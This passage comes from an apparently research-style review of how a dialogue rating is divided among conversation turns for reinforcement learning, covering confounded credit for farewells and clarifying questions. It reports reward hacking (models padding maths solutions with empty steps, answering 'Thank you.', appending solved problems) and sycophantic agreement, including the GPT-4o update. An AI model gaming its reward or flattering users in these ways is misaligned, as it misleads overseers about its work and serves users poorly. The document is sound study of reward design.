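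Regression on the total score has a related weakness, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. Later situations contain a record of what came before, so a model can predict the score from the end of an episode and give no credit to the action that caused that score. The customer's "it works" predicts the rating better than the fix does because some fixes fail, and once the model has that sentence, the fix adds little to the prediction.

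Their remedy is to give the model only the difference between consecutive situations, assuming that these differences are statistically independent. This assumption fails in conversations because the difference at the last turn includes the customer's thanks, which depend on the fix.

Making each forecast after the customer replies to a message would help more here. The message with the fix would then get credit for the whole rise from 6 to 9, and the farewell would get none.

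A final summary gains credit from its position in the same way, because an assistant usually sums up a solution after it has worked. The summary also repeats the words of the fix. A reward model that has learned to score those words highly may reward them again in the summary, even though the user learns nothing new.

### Satisfied users stay to say thanks

Some dissatisfied customers leave before the assistant can say goodbye. Suppose that 50 of 100 customers rate their conversation 9 and the other 50 rate it 3. Of the satisfied customers, 80 per cent write a thank-you and receive a farewell, while only 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do. Conversations with a farewell then average 8.3, and those without one average 4.1.

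A regression that only detects whether a farewell is present would credit the farewell with the 4.2-point difference. A policy that added a farewell to the other 55 conversations would raise its average inferred reward by 2.3 points without changing any rating. A better reward model would also use the rest of the conversation and could find other explanations for the high scores. But it would have few examples of farewells to unhappy customers, and so little evidence that farewells don't raise ratings.

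Some evidence suggests that users who are willing to continue a conversation rate it higher. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022), a spoken agent offered to tell users a story, and those who accepted generally rated the conversation higher than those who declined. The story may have pleased them, or they may already have liked the agent. Because users chose whether to hear the story, comparing the two groups cannot show which explanation is right. More agreeable people also gave higher ratings, so an assistant that talks to such people will probably have more friendly exchanges and better scores, whatever it contributes.

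In logs of conversations between people, it can be impossible to tell from the text alone whether a pleasantry improved the rating. Zhang proves this with a small constructed case, which can be adapted to a phone call. Suppose a human agent can hear whether a caller is relaxed or in a hurry, but the transcript doesn't show it. The agent jokes with relaxed callers and is brief with hurried ones, and every caller gives the top rating. One possibility is that everyone enjoys the jokes and relaxed callers would have resented a brief answer, in which case joking helps on average. But it may be that everyone is happy with a brief answer and hurried callers would have resented a joke, so joking hurts on average. The transcripts and ratings would be the same in both cases.

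This problem disappears when a language model wrote the assistant's messages from the text alone. Only chance then determines which message follows a given text, so it is fair to compare the average scores of different messages after the same text. But the same long conversation rarely occurs twice, so the reward model has to generalise from similar ones, and selection can bias its estimates again.

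### Ratings that give the end more weight

A closing may also earn its credit in a narrow sense, because people's overall judgement of a conversation depends heavily on how it ends. The best evidence is a randomised experiment in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024), in which 257 people carried out three banking or insurance tasks with a prototype chatbot. The chatbot failed on the first task for some participants, on the second or third for others, and on none for the rest. Each time it failed, it misread the request, asked for a rephrasing and then gave up. After the tasks, participants rated their overall trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

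| Tasks | No failure | First task failed | Second task failed | Third task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Low stakes | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

A failure on the last task reduced trust about twice as much as the same failure on the first. A later success seems to repair much of the damage. People whose first task failed rated their trust in the chatbot at about 1 out of 7 for that task and about 6 for the next. However, the experiment measured trust rather than satisfaction and varied task failure rather than how the chatbot said goodbye, so it doesn't show that a warm goodbye can raise ratings.

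Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, come closer to testing that. Their chatbot took part in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which members of the public talked to university teams' systems and rated them from 1 to 5. Some conversations stopped at once when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave. In others, the chatbot asked whether the user would like to stop and then exchanged pleasantries. Users rated the conversations with the goodbye 11 per cent higher.

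Larionov and colleagues attribute the difference to the goodbye because the two groups were otherwise indistinguishable. But the groups were not randomly assigned. How a user tried to leave determined which ending they got, and an impatient user may well word their exit differently from a contented one.

They also trained a neural network to predict ratings from 15,576 conversations. Its typical error was 1.04 points when it read the whole conversation, 1.24 when it read only the second half and 1.44 when it read only the first. A forecaster that relies mostly on late turns will give them more credit when the rating is redistributed. The result is weaker evidence about how users themselves judge conversations because, as Larionov and colleagues point out, a breakdown that drives a user away necessarily happens near the end.

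*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than the preceding turns did. This need not be a bias, since a successful last suggestion is often what the user came for. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) draws on older psychological research in which both the first and the last items shape an overall judgement. The last items count for more when people judge immediately, as they do in a survey that appears when the chat closes.

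To the extent that ratings depend on how a dialogue ends, a split that gives the last turn extra points describes the rating correctly. The fault is in the dialogue score, which measures something other than how much the assistant helped. Training on fresh ratings with a single reward per dialogue would have the same fault.

### Cheerful users and agreeable replies

A friendly tone early in a conversation often reflects the user's mood. The chatbot Tartan began by asking users how they were, so they answered before it could do much for them. Users whose answers the software classed as "great" later gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher on the five-point scale than those whose answers it classed as "unhappy".

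Suppose two users tell a chatbot how they are feeling. One is in a great mood and rates the conversation 4, while the other is unhappy and rates it 2.6. If each conversation has four turns, an even split gives every turn 1.0 in the first conversation and 0.65 in the second. "That's great to hear" therefore receives 0.35 more than "I'm sorry to hear that", although the gap comes entirely from the moods the users were in before either reply.

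An even split is an extreme case, but Ren and colleagues' randomised regression tends towards it because its penalty favours similar rewards within a conversation. Yu and colleagues tested a scheme that also rewards every message equally, but gives each one the full score instead of a share.

As with the farewell, once the reward model links the extra credit to cheerful wording, the policy can exploit that link by being cheerful with anyone.

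Agreement gets unearned credit in a similar way. In the Tartan data, conversations in which the user agreed with the chatbot at least once had ratings 9 per cent higher than conversations with at least one disagreement. If a customer blames a failed export on the printer, an assistant can agree and keep the exchange pleasant, or check and perhaps have to contradict the customer. A reward model fitted to such ratings may credit the agreeable reply because it resembles higher-rated conversations. Whole-dialogue training can also reinforce the agreement because friendly turns follow it.

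### What policies did with overrated steps in mathematics

The closest measurements of such exploits come from mathematical reasoning, where a language model writes a solution in steps and a process reward model scores each step for correctness. Most of these reward models learn from labels on individual steps rather than by splitting a total score. The experiments therefore show how a policy responds to overrated steps, but not how often splitting a total score produces them.

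In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The model received 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for each step. It solved 24.9 per cent of the test problems before training and 30.6 per cent when trained with the answer reward alone. With the step rewards added, it fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data.

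The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. Six steps like the first two would earn more reward than a correct answer, and the whole solution earned 146.

Empty steps earn credit partly because of how steps are labelled. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A problem that could be solved before an empty step can still be solved after it, so the step counts as correct. They confirmed the weakness by padding a correct solution with nonsense or copies of one of its own steps, which raised its total reward far above the original's. A fixed penalty for each step did not reliably remove the advantage.

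They then tried two corrections. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 adds nothing to the total and a step that scores 0.5 subtracts 0.4, so extra steps can never raise the total.

The second correction uses differences. Each step receives its own score minus the score of the next step, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets none. From any step before the last onwards, these differences add up to that step's own score:

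$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_k$$

Each earlier step is thus reinforced by its own score and by the final answer, while the last step depends on the answer alone. In a conversation, this scheme would give a final farewell no turn reward, and an overrated message in the middle could no longer inflate the credit of earlier turns. That message's own reward would still be too high, so the policy could still prefer it to a better message.

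Accuracy was 30.3 per cent with clipping, 30.7 per cent with differences and 31.4 per cent with both. The corrections stopped the collapse, but the step rewards then improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over the answer reward alone.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) changed how training combines the rewards for each step. They blame the practice of summing later rewards, because the possible size of the sum grows with the number of steps. In one of their examples, a model wrote three steps of general thinking and then six steps of a flawed solution. The thinking scored well and the errors badly, so training on sums made the thinking more likely and the solving less likely. The model ended up describing how it might solve a problem without ever solving it.

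Their alternative values a solution by its worst step. If the lowest score is at step $w$, the weights are

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_T) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Adding a second "Understand pattern" cannot raise the minimum reward. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the sum of rewards collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved model averaged 49.3 per cent.

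But the exploit was only delayed until about update 270, when the step rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply to mathematical problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores the steps of a solution from left to right, without access to later steps, so it gave a high score to a harmless remark even when that remark was the whole answer. A turn-level reward model for conversations has the same limitation.

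Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this late failure in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3 per cent. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards on another model, training still collapsed within five updates after the answer checker first accepted a long, repetitive solution. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition measure missed.

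The minimum also suits mathematics better than conversation, because one false step can ruin a proof, whereas a helpful conversation may contain a turn that looks unproductive. In the earlier example of the ambiguous question, the careful dialogue contains a clarifying question with a reward of −0.1, while the lowest reward in the hasty dialogue is 0.2. The minimum therefore ranks the hasty dialogue higher, although the sum correctly ranked the careful one higher. Using the minimum prevents extra farewells from raising a dialogue's score, but it makes the score more sensitive to a single underrated turn.

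Later experiments show that the exploit depends closely on how the reward is calculated. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model partly for the fraction of its steps that were correct, and the model split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the fraction is 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.95 without fixing the mistake.

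Another of their formulas divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so five correct steps earned 0.2 each and a single correct step earned 1. Training compared each step with the average of all steps in the group, and the model learned to put its entire solution into one step.

Rahman and colleagues also found an exploit in mathematics that resembles the final summary. Without strict format rules, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Similarly, in conversation, a tidy closing account of something the assistant did well could lead a language model judge to overlook the request that the assistant failed to meet.

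Repetition appears in other settings too. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two kinds of step reward rose quickly while solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. A third, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, did not show this pattern. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those humans write. An early reward measured how many of the human points a critique covered, and the model wrote too many points. With a later version, it repeated identical critiques until the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

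### Which exploits have appeared in chatbots?

Excessive agreement is the only exploit on this list with a prominent case in a deployed chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

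Users gave those thumbs ratings to individual replies, so nobody had to infer each reply's contribution to a conversation's score. The episode shows that users' approval can reward agreement directly, but not whether splitting a conversation's score among its replies makes the problem worse. Most research on the subject doesn't show this either. For example, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) lists excessive agreement and a preference for long answers among the common failures of reward models, and notes that stronger optimisation amplifies them, but both occur without any splitting of scores.

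| Exploit | Nearest observation | Status in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Adding farewells and thanks | Models replied "Thank you." to mathematical problems | Predicted |
| Restating the answer as a summary | Models repeated steps or appended solved problems | Predicted |
| Agreeing before checking | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Seen, with ratings of single replies |
| Stretching the conversation | Models split solutions into needless steps | Predicted for extra turns |
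| Cutting the conversation short | Models put whole solutions into one step or gave none | Predicted |

The predictions that involve extra turns are less certain than the mathematical results might suggest. A model solving a problem can write any number of steps, but a chatbot needs a reply before it can take another turn, and a user who has already said goodbye twice will probably not answer a third time. This limit does not apply if a simulated user always replies, or if the policy puts the thanks, summary and farewell into a single message.

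## Why can a necessary clarifying question be scored as a mistake, or as too good?

Clarifying questions can lose credit because an assistant mostly asks them when a request is vague or difficult, and such conversations tend to get lower ratings even if the question helped. Farewells, by contrast, gain credit because they appear in conversations that went well. But some ratings and training methods give clarifying questions more credit than they deserve.

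### Questions come with hard requests

Suppose a support team has 200 rated conversations, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. The assistant asked a clarifying question far more often when the problem was hard, but within each half, which customers got one was random. The average ratings are as follows.

| Requests | With a question | Without a question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
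| Easy | 9.0 (20 conversations) | 8.5 (80 conversations) | +0.5 |
| Hard | 5.0 (80 conversations) | 3.0 (20 conversations) | +2.0 |
| All | 5.8 (100 conversations) | 7.4 (100 conversations) | −1.6 |

Asking the question raises the rating in both halves. But conversations with a question average 1.6 points lower overall, because most of them began with a hard request. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

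A regression whose only input is whether a question is present would assign the question a reward of −1.6. If training on that reward produced a policy that never asked, the average inferred score would rise from 6.6 to 7.4, while the true average rating would fall from 6.6 to 5.75. A policy that always asked would have had a true average rating of 7.0.

A turn-level reward model can do better because it also reads the request. If the wording shows that the problem is hard, the model can lower the reward of every possible reply by the same amount, which does not change the policy's choice between them. But to separate the effect of a hard request from the effect of a question, it needs examples of hard requests where no question was asked. The table has only 20. A careful support team's logs might contain none, and a reward model could then fit the ratings equally well by lowering the reward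 for hard requests or for questions.

Running forecasts remove some of this confounding, because the forecast after the customer's opening message already includes any difficulty that the message reveals. Hidden difficulty is harder to handle. Suppose a customer mentions only when asked that the file is damaged, and the forecast falls from 6 to 4. If the method forecasts after each customer reply, which helps keep farewells from being credited for good news, the question gets −2 for uncovering bad news. Other customers will answer with good news, so the gains and losses cancel out on average if the forecasts are correct. But if forecasts for vague requests are too high, questions will lose credit on average. If the assistant guesses instead of asking, the drop comes in a later turn.

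The best measurements of such confounding come from Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied 4,861 counsellors with at least 80 conversations each. Counsellors used more positive language in conversations that people rated as helpful. But people who are harder to help may also talk about bleaker things, which gives counsellors fewer chances to reply positively.

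To separate counsellors' habits from their circumstances, the researchers measured each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half. They then compared only counsellors on the same shift, where the service assigns people to counsellors at random. After these corrections, choosing counsellors for their positive language no longer looked likely to improve outcomes. The link between long conversations and a proper ending, as opposed to the person falling silent, had seemed strong but was no longer statistically significant. Longer messages and replies that echoed the person's own words still looked useful for ratings.

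The study did not test clarifying questions. Its correction also works only for a counsellor's general habits, so it cannot supply a reward for a single message.

*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) found that search users were less satisfied when they had to clarify an earlier query than when they made most other kinds of follow-up. Those clarifications came from users, not from the system, but the finding suggests that clarification is often a sign that a conversation is going badly. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), also a study of search, reports that clarifying questions help significantly with short and ambiguous queries. If the same holds for chatbots, clarifying questions help most in the conversations that are likely to score badly.

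### The cost comes before the benefit

A clarifying question requires effort from the user immediately, but its benefit comes a turn or more later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models of the time rarely asked such questions. Those models' training relied on people's choices between single replies, which have the weakness that Lang and colleagues describe.

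Majority voting can make this worse, even if raters do see the result. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40 per cent mean another. A guess at the more common meaning is worth 1 to the majority and 0.4 to everyone else, who must correct the assistant. A question gets everyone the right answer, but the extra effort lowers its value to 0.9 for each person. On average, the guess is worth 0.76 and the question 0.9, yet 60 per cent of people would vote for the guess.

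Redistribution can avoid the single-reply error because it starts from a score for the finished conversation. But if it credits the answer instead of the clarifying question that made the answer possible, one-turn training will still undervalue the question, as in the earlier example of the ambiguous request.

A hand-written scoring rule can have the same bias. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), an evaluation of how models resolve ambiguity, counts wrong assumptions and irrelevant questions as sources of dissatisfaction. It says that a fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would favour making assumptions. Its rule therefore divides the penalty by $\kappa^n$, where $n$ is the number of relevant user preferences still unresolved and $\kappa$ is between 2 and 3. With $\kappa=2$, an irrelevant question receives an eighth of the full penalty when three preferences are unresolved, and the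 full penalty when none are.

### Scoring a question by what follows it

The value of a question depends on how the conversation would have gone without it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, show that randomly assigning people to chatbots identifies the effect of the assignment, but not always the effect of a particular message, because the user and the chatbot produce the conversation together. For instance, a therapist might calm a rude chatbot, while an internet troll would provoke it. To isolate the effect of one message, researchers need further assumptions or an experiment that intervenes on the message itself.

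Simulated users make such interventions easy to run. A developer can copy a conversation, add a clarifying question to one copy and a direct answer to the other, and let a language model continue both as the user. Both copies begin with the same request, so its difficulty doesn't favor either message.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used this idea with factual questions that people had typed into Google. Many had several acceptable answers, depending on what the person meant. They created one simulated user for each answer and had each one reply to the model's clarifying question. A second model then tried to give each user the right answer. Training favoured the clarifying questions that led to the right answer for the largest share of users.

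The comparison was with a reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The scores below are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the system's answers match the acceptable ones.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always ask, questions chosen by the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
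| Always ask, questions chosen by simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead added between 4.4 and 5.6 points over the single-reply reward model. Because these systems always asked a clarifying question, the gain came from better questions, not from choosing when to ask.

Another version could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly, and its training broke ties in favour of direct answers to discourage needless questions. With Llama 2, it answered 44 per cent of requests directly. Its choices matched people's labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 52.1 per cent for random choices at the same rate. It beat random choices by more, 61.9 to 55.4 per cent, on a measure that also takes into account whether the model's direct answer would have been correct. The model had learned something about when it needed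 clarification, which differs slightly from when a person would find the request unclear.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a message is the expected score of the whole conversation once the assistant has sent it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t\mid s_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid s_t,a_t)}\left[R^*(s_t,a_t,f\mid g)\right]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $R^*$ scores the full conversation. The score combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length. The method estimates the expectation by sampling three continuations of at most two turns for each message, with a language model playing the user.

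Each turn receives an estimate of the entire dialogue score rather than a share of it, so training on single turns can still account for later effects. Adding the rewards of several turns would count the same outcome more than once.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, three rewards ranked the same two replies differently. A user asks for code to break a text file into words but doesn't say how. One reply is a complete program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks what the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. A measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. With two or three simulated turns after each reply, the question scored much higher.

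The training results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model point the same way.

| Task | Original model | Original model prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On document writing, Wu and colleagues also trained models on three kinds of immediate reward, and all three did worse than the rewards that looked ahead. The comparison did not include a model trained on one score per dialogue, so the results support looking ahead but don't show that it works better than training on that single score.

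In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants from the table. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. People took longer with the prompted model than with the original, and one complained that the prompted model asked the same questions over and over.

Later methods avoid simulating a future for every message. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which concerns incomplete descriptions of software problems, first measures which kinds of missing information most affect whether a coding agent succeeds. A quarter of the reward then depends on whether a question seeks an influential kind of information. The rest depends on whether the description already contains the answer, whether the questions are specific to the problem, and whether a user could answer them. The method uses measured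 effects on success, but a kind of information that usually matters may be irrelevant to a particular problem.

*SpeakRL* (2025) moves further from measured outcomes by using a language model to judge the quality of each question. It reports more successful tasks and shorter dialogues after training, so rewarding questions directly does not necessarily make conversations longer.

### When questions get too much credit

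A reward that corrects the bias against questions can also make a model ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested a CollabLLM model, trained on coding tasks, on ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but also on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. It had become more likely to ask in general, and somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

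The engagement rating may contribute to clarifying questions being scored too highly. In Wu and colleagues' published instructions for judging interactivity, the top mark goes to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A judge following these instructions can reward a question even if its answer changes nothing. This partly explains why interactivity in document writing rose from 46 to 92 out of 100.

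Human ratings can also be too generous. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it made a recommendation. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

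People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time checking its recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the question was about a preference and the error involved a requirement.

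If such users rated the conversation at its end, their rating would partly reflect feeling understood, even when the recommendation was wrong. The dialogue score itself would therefore overstate the question's value. Comparing conversations with the same request would not remove this error, nor would simulating future turns if the simulated user reacted as these people did.

Trained reward models vary in the same way. In one tutoring conversation from Wang and colleagues, the implicit reward soon ranked an early turn that resolved an ambiguity above all others. In a multi-turn run from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a counselling model exploited its reward model by putting several questions in one reply. So no general correction, such as a fixed bonus for every question, would suit all data and methods.

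Success rates alone don't show this excess. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for extra turns, found that K2-Think V2 succeeded relatively often but had a strongly negative total reward because it took too many turns. GPT-4.1, which does not use an explicit reasoning mode, came close to the best achievable reward. How large the excess looks depends on the penalty per turn, which a benchmark's designers must choose.

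### How simulated users change the value of asking

A clarifying question is worth less if the user volunteers everything beforehand, as simulated users often do. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks with each of seven language models playing the customer. Each customer's private instructions included waiting for the agent to ask before disclosing specific information. Breaking that instruction was the most common failure. One telecom customer, for example, opened by giving a name and telephone number.

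Early disclosure hardly affected the task reward. The agent's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower on average when it occurred, though the direction of the difference varied across models and types of task. But among successful conversations, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer calls to its software tools when the customer disclosed too much, so it received the same reward for gathering less information.

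Jain and Sandhu did not train the agent, so these figures show a change in the conversations, not in a policy. But the change would probably affect training. If the customer has already supplied the telephone number, asking for it makes the conversation longer without making success more likely. No redistribution method can learn from such conversations that the question is useful. A policy trained on them may then fail to ask real customers, who don't always volunteer the number.

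Other simulated users make questions look too valuable. Wu and colleagues instructed their simulated users to be vague at first and to save effort, which leaves more for the assistant to ask about. Some real users may behave this way, but the reward for asking depends on how many do.

The simulated users in Zhang, Knox and Choi's study had a different advantage over real ones, because they knew the answers to their own factual questions. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still give a hint that a person who really wanted to know the answer could not have given. Such hints may help explain why clarification improved results even on unambiguous requests, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.0 with direct answers to 38.3 with clarification.

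The choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. Language models scored each finished conversation. When an ordinary language model played the user, training raised the average score in conversations with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, participants chose the trained assistant over the original in 50.6 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance.

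When Suh and colleagues instead used a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original in 58.1 per cent of comparisons. The study did not measure clarifying questions separately, but it shows that a large gain with a cooperative simulated user may not benefit real users at all, even when the score is not split among turns.

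CollabLLM also trained with an ordinary language model as the user, and people did prefer the resulting assistant. But it used a larger model and a different reward, and it simulated how conversations might continue after individual messages. Any of these could explain why the results differed. In Suh and colleagues' case, a test with an unfamiliar simulated user would have given some warning, because the first assistant's 20-point gain shrank to 12 points when it talked to the simulated user trained on real messages.

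## What happened to models trained on redistributed scores?

The collapses in mathematics came from reward models trained on labels for individual steps. Models trained on rewards made by dividing up a single score have also got worse, both in casual conversation and in a simulated web shop. The web shop experiment is the clearer case of reward hacking because the researchers tracked the inferred reward and the true success rate in the same training run.

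### One rating for half an hour of talk

The first such test with conversations was GELI, in 2024. Lee and colleagues used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls averaging 31 minutes. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it. More than three quarters of the ratings were at least 70 out of 100, so a model has few bad conversations from which to learn what to avoid.

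The researchers fitted a small reward model to 500 calls using the randomised regression of Ren and colleagues, and tested it on 50 others. The fit was weak, with a mean squared error of 172, against 245 for always guessing the average rating. In rating points, the typical error fell from 15.7 to 13.1. A forecast-based split in the style of RUDDER and an even split both did worse than the constant guess, with mean squared errors of 286 and 394.

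The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then wrote the next reply in a stored conversation. The reward model scored that one reply, and PPO updated the policy. This is one-turn training because nothing that might have followed the reply affects its weight.

To evaluate the result, 300 crowd workers read conversation excerpts, each with six possible next replies, and ticked every reply that met a given description. One of the six was what the person on the call had actually said. The table shows the percentage of replies ticked for four of the eight descriptions, and the average reward GELI's reward model gave each kind of reply.

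| Source of the reply | Would talk to it again | Likely to make the user feel positive | Specific | Makes sense | GELI reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the call | 17.3 | 16.3 | 82.7 | 85.3 | – |
| Llama 2 before training | 28.0 | 26.7 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| Trained on regression alone | 11.3 | 16.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 0.507 |
| Trained on facial expressions alone | 26.0 | 25.3 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 0.486 |
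| Trained on both (GELI) | 41.7 | 44.3 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 0.542 |

Training on the regression rewards made the model worse on all eight descriptions. The decline was larger on SODA, a set of machine-written conversations not used in training, where the share of replies that made sense fell from 90 to 47 per cent.

Almost all of this model's published replies consist of effusive agreement. When one speaker praised a college's handling of the pandemic, it answered, "Absolutely. Totally. It's like totally good. Real." When another described the family's cats, it replied that this was "totally not a pet situation". Some replies contain phrases that resemble its instructions, such as "(polite and kind)".

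GELI's reward model nevertheless scored these replies slightly higher than those of the original Llama 2, at 0.507 against 0.493. This doesn't quite meet the earlier definition of reward hacking, because the policy had trained on a different reward model that had never learned from facial expressions. The rise is also small, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of GELI's turn rewards. But the scores from GELI's reward model, which is closely related to the one used in training, did not reflect a large drop in quality.

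Adding facial expressions reversed the outcome. In this version, software classified the listener's face after each message. The reward model was trained to give turn rewards that added up to the rating, with each one close to 1 if the listener looked happy and close to 0 otherwise. The finished reward model still read only text. Willingness to talk to the chatbot again rose to 41.7 per cent, although using facial expressions alone had not raised it.

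The two reward models predict ratings about equally well, with errors of 172 for regression alone and 177 for GELI. But training on the regression rewards cut willingness to talk again by more than half, while training on GELI's raised it by about half. How closely turn rewards add up to the score is therefore a poor guide to whether they will help a policy. The facial expressions used in GELI provided some evidence about individual turns, which the total score does not.

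It is less certain how much GELI helped than that it helped. Lee and colleagues trained each model once, so part of any gap may be due to chance. The raters also preferred replies from Llama 2 without further training to those of the people on the calls, who often said something like "Yeah. Uh huh." This is normal while somebody else is talking but looks poor as a chatbot's reply. The questions put to raters seem to favour fuller answers, and GELI's published replies are often several sentences long.

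GELI violates two of the three invariance conditions, under which a wrong split of the score across turns leaves the best policy unchanged. Its turn rewards don't reliably add up to the true score, and the policy trains on one turn at a time. It meets the third condition because its reward model takes only the conversation so far and the new message as input.

### When a language model divides the rating

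*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, a 2025 follow-up, replaced the regression with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. In one version, o3-mini read only the transcript and the rating, while in another it also read descriptions of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, facial expression and other behaviour during each message. A small reward model then learned to predict o3-mini's turn rewards from text alone, and PPO trained Llama 2 on those predictions as before.

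New raters judged replies to 150 CANDOR excerpts, under an instruction not to go by length alone.

| Percentage of replies | Llama 2 before training | Regression alone | GELI | o3-mini, text only | o3-mini, text and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would talk to it again | 16.3 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Likely to make the user feel positive | 22.0 | 2.0 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Interesting | 8.7 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
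| Makes sense | 94.3 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Fluent | 92.3 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.3 |

The regression-trained model again did far worse than the untrained one. Both papers probably tested the same trained model, because where they print its reply to the same conversation, the replies match word for word. New raters confirmed that the replies are bad, but it is still unknown whether a new run of the same training would go wrong in the same way.

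The text-only version improved on the original Llama 2 on seven of nine descriptions and scored about a point lower on the other two. GELI's replies had become more likeable but less fluent and less sensible. Training on the language model's split of the scores largely avoided those declines on CANDOR.

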